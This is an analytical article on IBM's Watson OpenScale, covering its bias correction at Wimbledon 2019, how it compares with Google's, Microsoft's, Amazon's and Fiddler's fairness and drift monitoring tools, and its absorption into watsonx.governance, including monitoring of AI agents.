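IBM's most public use of the correction was at the Wimbledon tennis championships in July 2019. Since 2017 an IBM system had been choosing clips for Wimbledon's highlights videos. It analyzed 39 factors, such as players' gestures and the crowd's reactions, and gave each scene an "excitement score", according to Computerworld (2019). The videos were ready within two minutes of the end of a match, and Wimbledon's editors then chose which ones to publish, according to CCS Insight's *IBM Serves Up Its AI Progress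 at Wimbledon 2019* (2019).

Factors other than the quality of play can easily distort a score like this. Centre Court holds more people than the outside courts, so the same shot gets a louder cheer there. VentureBeat (2019) gives the example of Roger Federer, who would probably have more vocal support than the player ranked 89th in the world. Some players also celebrate more than others, and Sam Seddon of IBM pointed out in the Associated Press' *Wimbledon reworks AI tech to reduce bias in game highlights* that a shot can be good without a fist pump. In earlier years, specialists looked for these distortions by hand.

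"Bias" at Wimbledon therefore meant that a scene's score depended on something other than the tennis. It had little to do with discrimination in the legal sense, and the Associated Press described biased lending and face recognition as more serious examples. IBM engineers Aaron Baughman and colleagues used stronger language in a technical post that Computerworld quotes, writing of altering "potentially unethical excitement levels".

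To set up the correction, a team ranked more than 600 scenes from the 2018 championships by hand for how notable they were and fed them into OpenScale. During the tournament, one model combined the inputs into an excitement score and sent each result to OpenScale, which monitored the court and the average rank of the players in the match. OpenScale then trained a correcting model, as it would for loans. Baughman and colleagues wrote that, over time, this model would "slightly" boost the scores of matches between lower-ranked players, so that their highlights appeared alongside those of better players.

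IBM can't have used the loan method unchanged at Wimbledon. The 2018 algorithm handles yes-or-no predictions, but an excitement score is a number on a scale, and Lohia later wrote that earlier methods of this kind didn't work on models that predict numbers. IBM may have first turned the score into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scene was exciting enough to include.

The two attributes also don't fit IBM's account of them. In its post about the tournament, IBM (2019) gave the example of a passionate crowd favorite who produces more signs of excitement than "a more reserved, yet equally skilled, opponent". But those two players are in the same match, so they have the same average rank and the same court number. Correcting for either attribute can raise one match relative to another, but it can't separate the two players. If the correction raised every scene in a match equally, it would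 affect the choice of clips only when scenes from different matches competed for a place, and wouldn't change that match's own video. IBM's other example, a men's singles match on Centre Court against a girls' doubles match on Court 7, fits the two attributes much better.

Correcting for the court makes sense, since a bigger crowd makes more noise whatever the quality of the point. Correcting for rank is harder to justify, because higher-ranked players may produce more of the best tennis. If so, raising the scores of lower-ranked players gives them more exposure but displaces some better points. A tournament might reasonably want that, and IBM wrote of "equality of highlights". But that is a choice about exposure, whereas Stephen Hammer, IBM's chief technology officer for sports, described the result to Computerworld as "better accuracy and better point selection".

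IBM could have tested Hammer's claim by checking whether the corrected scores matched the hand ranking of the 2018 scenes better than the uncorrected scores did. Neither IBM's post nor the press coverage reports such a test or gives the number of clips from lower-ranked players or outside courts before and after the change. The published figures were about speed and audience. CCS Insight reported that the videos were ready 15 minutes faster than in previous years, and the figure of more than 14 million views dates from before IBM added OpenScale.

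Wimbledon worked as an advertisement to corporations that, according to Fortune (2019), were wary of machine learning because of biased data. Tennis was a cheerful example that anyone could follow, but it is weak evidence that the correction would help a bank.

IBM used OpenScale again at the US Open later that summer. According to TVBEurope, the tournament wanted particularly noisy players to get the same amount of coverage as quieter ones. Monitoring court and average rank couldn't have served that goal, which concerns individual players, so IBM would have needed to monitor something else.

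## Rival tools, and how OpenScale became part of watsonx.governance

The correction feature was also the clearest difference between OpenScale and its competitors. According to Vanian, Google's and Accenture's tools were already public when IBM launched the service in September 2018, Microsoft had said in May that it planned something similar, and a startup called Diveplan was promising an auditing tool by the end of the year.

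### What the early tools did

Google's What-If Tool is a visual program for exploring a model. A user can move the cut-off between approval and refusal, try different definitions of fairness and see what changes. According to *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021), the tool can also match a case with the most similar one that got a different prediction. For a refused applicant, that would be a similar applicant whom the model approved. OpenScale instead alters the applicant's own record until the prediction flips, which can produce a record that no real person could have. The What-If Tool avoids this problem by using a real applicant, but that applicant may differ from the refused one in several ways, so it's harder to tell which difference mattered.

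*FAT Forensics* (2019), which presents a rival free toolkit, criticized the What-If Tool for working only with models built in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. OpenScale's support for other vendors' models would have mattered to a bank with a mixture of systems. The same paper called OpenScale the most prominent commercial product of its kind, a comment on its visibility rather than how well it worked.

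Microsoft's best-known tool in this area became Fairlearn, a free library that measures bias and can also reduce it. One of its methods trains the model repeatedly, adjusting the penalties for different mistakes until the results for each group are close enough. Because this changes how the model weighs income and every other input, it can narrow gaps that OpenScale's correction does not. But the developers have to be able to retrain the model. OpenScale only needs to send cases to the model and read its predictions, so OpenScale suits a company that bought its model from somebody else.

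The analyst firm Bloor praised OpenScale in a two-page note from 2019. Several companies had announced ways to reduce bias during training, but as far as Bloor knew, only OpenScale could also do it at run time, while the model was making decisions. That seems plausible for 2019, given what Google and Microsoft offered. However, IBM hosts the note on its website, and it includes no statement about whether IBM paid for it. Bloor also expected IBM to let users download and inspect a "de-biased model" before putting it into use, but IBM's documentation from 2024 describes only the corrected endpoint and retraining by the customer.

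### Amazon's monitor

Amazon released SageMaker Model Monitor in December 2019, a year after IBM made OpenScale generally available. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues write in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2022) that the first version checked only for drift in the data. Customers then wanted to know whether a model was starting to treat groups differently, and Amazon added bias monitoring in December 2020.

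The result was a lot like OpenScale. It records a model's inputs and predictions, analyzes them in hourly batches and raises an alert when a measure of bias crosses a limit. Amazon had also started with tools for programmers, but about one in six of the customers it interviewed after launch preferred a graphical setup, so it built one. That weakened IBM's claim to be the vendor for people who don't write code.

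Unlike OpenScale, Model Monitor only covers models that run on SageMaker. It also only sends alerts, leaving the model's owner to make any correction. A bank might have had little use for OpenScale's correction anyway, because changing individual loan decisions by sex raises legal problems.

Amazon's Model Monitor accounts for chance more carefully than OpenScale, whose demonstration relies on a minimum of 200 records. Model Monitor resamples the recent records several times and recalculates the bias measure each time to show how much it could vary by chance. Nigenda and colleagues tested this on the census data that IBM's researchers also used, where the gap between two groups was about 20 percentage points. They set different limits for an acceptable gap and ran the check 100 times for each sample size. With about 2,000 records, the alarm was almost always right. With about 200, it was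 right more than 80% of the time when the limit was zero or slightly above the true gap, and a little less often when the limit was about 11 points.

Amazon chose 200 as its sample size based on this. That seems optimistic, because an error rate of nearly one in five is high for a check that runs every hour. The test was also fairly easy, since a real gap of 20 points is far above a limit of zero or 11. A gap just over the limit would be much harder to detect.

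Model Monitor can also raise an alert when a model starts relying on different inputs. It ranks the inputs by importance in the training data, ranks them again in live data, and calculates a score for how well the rankings agree:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $a$ is an input's importance in the training data, $f_i$ is the input that ranked $i$th in training, and $f'_i$ is the one that ranks $i$th now. A score of 1 means the order hasn't changed, and Amazon's alert goes off below 0.9. Suppose a loan model has three inputs with importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the top two swap places, the score is about 0.91, which is too high to trigger the alert. A lender would surely want to know if, say, a person's neighborhood now had more influence on its model's output than their income.

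| Tool | When people use it | Models it accepts | Changes predictions? | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | Mainly before deployment | TensorFlow only, as of 2019 | No | Developers |
| Fairlearn | Mainly before deployment | Models the user can train or adjust | Yes | Developers |
| OpenScale | After deployment | Models from many vendors | Yes, through the debiased endpoint | Business users and developers |
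| SageMaker Model Monitor | After deployment | Models hosted on SageMaker | No | Data scientists |

Nigenda and colleagues list OpenScale alongside other monitoring products, including ones from Google, Microsoft and the startup Fiddler, but they don't test Amazon's product against any of them.

### The case against a fixed threshold

Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022) made a more basic criticism in *FairCanary*. Ghosh and Shanbhag did most of their work on the paper while employed at Fiddler, which gave them a commercial reason to find fault with existing monitors, but their argument is worth taking seriously. Many models produce a number, such as a credit score or a salary, and somebody has to decide which numbers count as favorable before a disparate impact ratio can be calculated. In one of their examples, about 95% of both groups get the favorable outcome at one cut-off, but moving the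 cut-off slightly changes the rates to 60% and 90%. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.67 even though the model hasn't changed.

Their alternative is called Quantile Demographic Disparity, or QDD. It sorts each group by score and divides it into the same number of equal bins, so that the top tenth of women, for example, can be compared with the top tenth of men. For each bin $b$:

$$\text{QDD}_b = \text{women's average score in bin } b - \text{men's average score in bin } b$$

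The answer is in the same units as the prediction, and nobody has to choose a favorable outcome or wait to find out which predictions were right.

Ghosh and colleagues tried this on an invented model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. The model doesn't use gender. On the second day, they simulated a software fault that recorded every woman as having no postgraduate degree, which cost each woman who had one $20,000 in predicted salary. QDD went from $156 to −$8,677. (That is more than their settings imply. Only a fifth of the job seekers have the higher degree, so the women's average should have dropped by about $4,000.) The disparate impact ratio depended on the cut-off:

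| Salary counted as favorable | Ratio on day one | Ratio on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Above $100,000 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Above $200,000 | 1.03 | 0.66 |

An alert threshold of 0.8 would have revealed the fault only at the $200,000 cut-off. This is partly because 0.8 is a loose threshold. The 95% limit in IBM's loan demonstration would also have revealed the fault at $100,000. OpenScale's combined score would not have revealed it at any cut-off, because the model doesn't use gender.

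The experiment is a weaker test of QDD than it looks because Ghosh and colleagues used a single bin, which turns QDD into the difference between two averages. With one bin, a model that overpaid the best-paid women and underpaid the rest could score zero. More bins would fix this, but somebody has to choose how many. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that FairCanary also needs an alert threshold, and they recommend using QDD alongside the older measures. This seems right for a loan model, because applicants care most about whether they get the loan. A gap in scores among people who would all be approved matters less, unless the score also sets the interest rate.

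FairCanary's most useful idea may be its method for explaining a gap. If the software already has a list of weights for each prediction, it can average them separately for women and men, then subtract one set of averages from the other. The differences add up exactly to the QDD. On the second day, most of the gap came from education, which would lead a developer to the fault. OpenScale's search for indirect bias offers only correlations. However, FairCanary assumes that the company already explains every prediction, which would take a lot of computation with OpenScale's method.

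FairCanary also includes an optional correction, which gives each woman the score of the man with the same rank. At the invented bank from earlier, this would raise the women's approvals from 60 to 80, compared with 62 under IBM's method. But some women would then get better scores than men with identical applications. Ghosh and colleagues defend the correction only where bias is the sole reasonable explanation for the gap and affects everyone in the group equally, and a lender could rarely show both.

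IBM's emphasis on fairness remained fairly unusual. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry works and found that methods for monitoring accuracy and drift were more mature and got much more attention than methods for monitoring responsible use. Researchers are still building fairness monitors. *FairMon* (2026) presents one that lets people without monitoring expertise write a fairness requirement and monitor whether a system meets it. Its developers tried it on the COMPAS criminal-justice case and on data from the European Union's database of decisions by online platforms.

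### From a monitor to a governance suite

In 2019, after adding "Watson" to the product's name, IBM introduced the recommended bias monitors that appear in the loan demonstration. ITPro's headline, *IBM to snuff out AI bias with updated Watson OpenScale*, was an overstatement, since recommending what to monitor can't remove bias.

The accounting firm KPMG used OpenScale in a service called AI in Control, and the American lender Regions Bank was a customer. Their use of it suggests that large companies found the monitoring useful, but it isn't evidence that anyone's lending became fairer.

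From 2021 IBM put more effort into governance, meaning the records, approvals and responsibilities around a model. It announced watsonx.governance in May 2023 and released it that December. By January 2024, IBM's cloud customers were opening OpenScale from within watsonx.governance, according to IBM's *Managing the Watson OpenScale service*.

IBM describes watsonx.governance as a combination of three older products with added features for generative AI. OpenScale measures how a model behaves. AI Factsheets records each model's history, such as how a team built it and who approved it. OpenPages is IBM's software for managing risk, and its Model Risk Governance features let a company assess models and assign work on them. On IBM's cloud, customers must connect OpenPages themselves to get the full governance console, according to IBM's *Use watsonx.governance to analyze your AI with trust and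 transparency*.

The combination could help a bank follow up on alerts. OpenScale might report that a loan model was refusing too many women, but somebody still had to investigate, decide what to do and record the decision. A workflow can make that a named person's job, although it can't improve the alert itself.

The records may also be less complete than a bank would expect. In a review on AWS's *IBM watsonx.governance as a Service* page, a customer complained that a second evaluation on the same day overwrote the first in the factsheet, whereas OpenScale kept the history. This is only one customer's report, and IBM may have fixed the problem since. But a bank that found bias in a model in the morning and retested it in the afternoon would want both results on file.

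IBM also made watsonx.governance work with a competing product, Amazon SageMaker. In June 2025 it improved a link that copies governance records between the two, according to IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service*. A company could therefore run its models on Amazon's platform and manage their governance records on IBM's.

### Text and agents

Much of the newer work on the suite concerns generative models, which produce text, and agents, which use such models to carry out tasks. The AWS reviewer mentions ROUGE and BLEU, two common measures that count the words or phrases a model's output shares with a reference text written by a person. IBM's measures for agents include whether an answer is relevant to the question, according to Converge Digest's *IBM debuts new platform to manage agentic AI risk at scale*. The same release connected watsonx.governance to a security product that looks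 for "shadow agents", agents that a company runs without having registered them.

IBM then brought this monitoring to agents in live use through watsonx Orchestrate, its product for building agents. IBM's *Now GA* argues that knowing an agent is running isn't enough, because agents take many steps, use other software and don't always behave the same way twice.

None of these measures compares groups of people. A bank's agent could give relevant answers 95% of the time overall and still do much worse for customers who write in their second language. To detect this, the bank would have to record each customer's group and compare scores between groups, much as OpenScale does with approvals. It would also have to decide what a good outcome is, which is harder for a conversation than for a loan. But if the agent itself approves or refuses loans, the old ratio still works, and the bank only needs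 to log the decisions.

IBM's marketing has changed along with the product. In June 2026 the research firm Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, a chart that ranks vendors by their vision and their ability to carry it out, and placed IBM among the leaders. *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* (Ashoori and Byrd, 2026) presents this as recognition of IBM's approach to risk, compliance and accountability. It doesn't mention bias or fairness, the main selling point in 2018. The upcoming features it lists include an inventory of a company's AI systems and a tool that tracks new regulations. *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Livingston and Ashoori, 2026) reports that in November Gartner also named IBM a leader in managing agents.

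Gartner is more independent than IBM, but its rankings reflect its opinions of companies and their products. They don't establish how the competing tools compare, which Vanian had called unclear in 2018. To find out which monitor is best at catching a biased loan model, someone would need to test several monitors on the same biased models.

IBM may have made these changes because companies were buying generative AI, regulators were asking for documentation, and one suite is simpler to sell than three products. Its product pages describe the new arrangement but don't explain the decision.

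### OpenScale in late 2026

Customers who run IBM's software on their own systems can still install OpenScale separately. According to IBM, version 5.4.0 comes with two editions of Cloud Pak for Data, IBM's data platform, and with a watsonx.governance license. The separate version evaluates only traditional machine-learning models, and customers need the full suite for generative AI. IBM has largely dropped the OpenScale name on its cloud. OpenScale's old catalog address now leads to watsonx.governance, where IBM has reused OpenScale's description almost word for word under the new name.

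IBM seems to be maintaining OpenScale more than developing it. The June and August 2025 releases contained only bug fixes and security patches, according to IBM's *What's new and changed in Watson OpenScale*. In October, IBM added a notice that it would remove the "classic" drift evaluation from version 5.3 and that customers should switch to a newer one, which also handles prompts for language models. The classic evaluation is probably the one in the loan demonstration.

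The debiased endpoint has probably survived too, although the evidence is older. IBM's *Reviewing debiased transactions*, last updated in October 2024, still recommends that customers call the endpoint from their own applications. The description of version 5.4.0 still includes "mitigate bias" but doesn't mention an endpoint. The 2024 page describes passive debiasing as automatic, but then says that debiasing is off for new deployments unless the customer changes a setting in code. IBM doesn't explain why it is off by default, but the extra calls to the model cost money, and some customers may have had legal doubts. A company that sets up a fairness monitor and leaves that setting alone will get alerts about bias but no corrected predictions.
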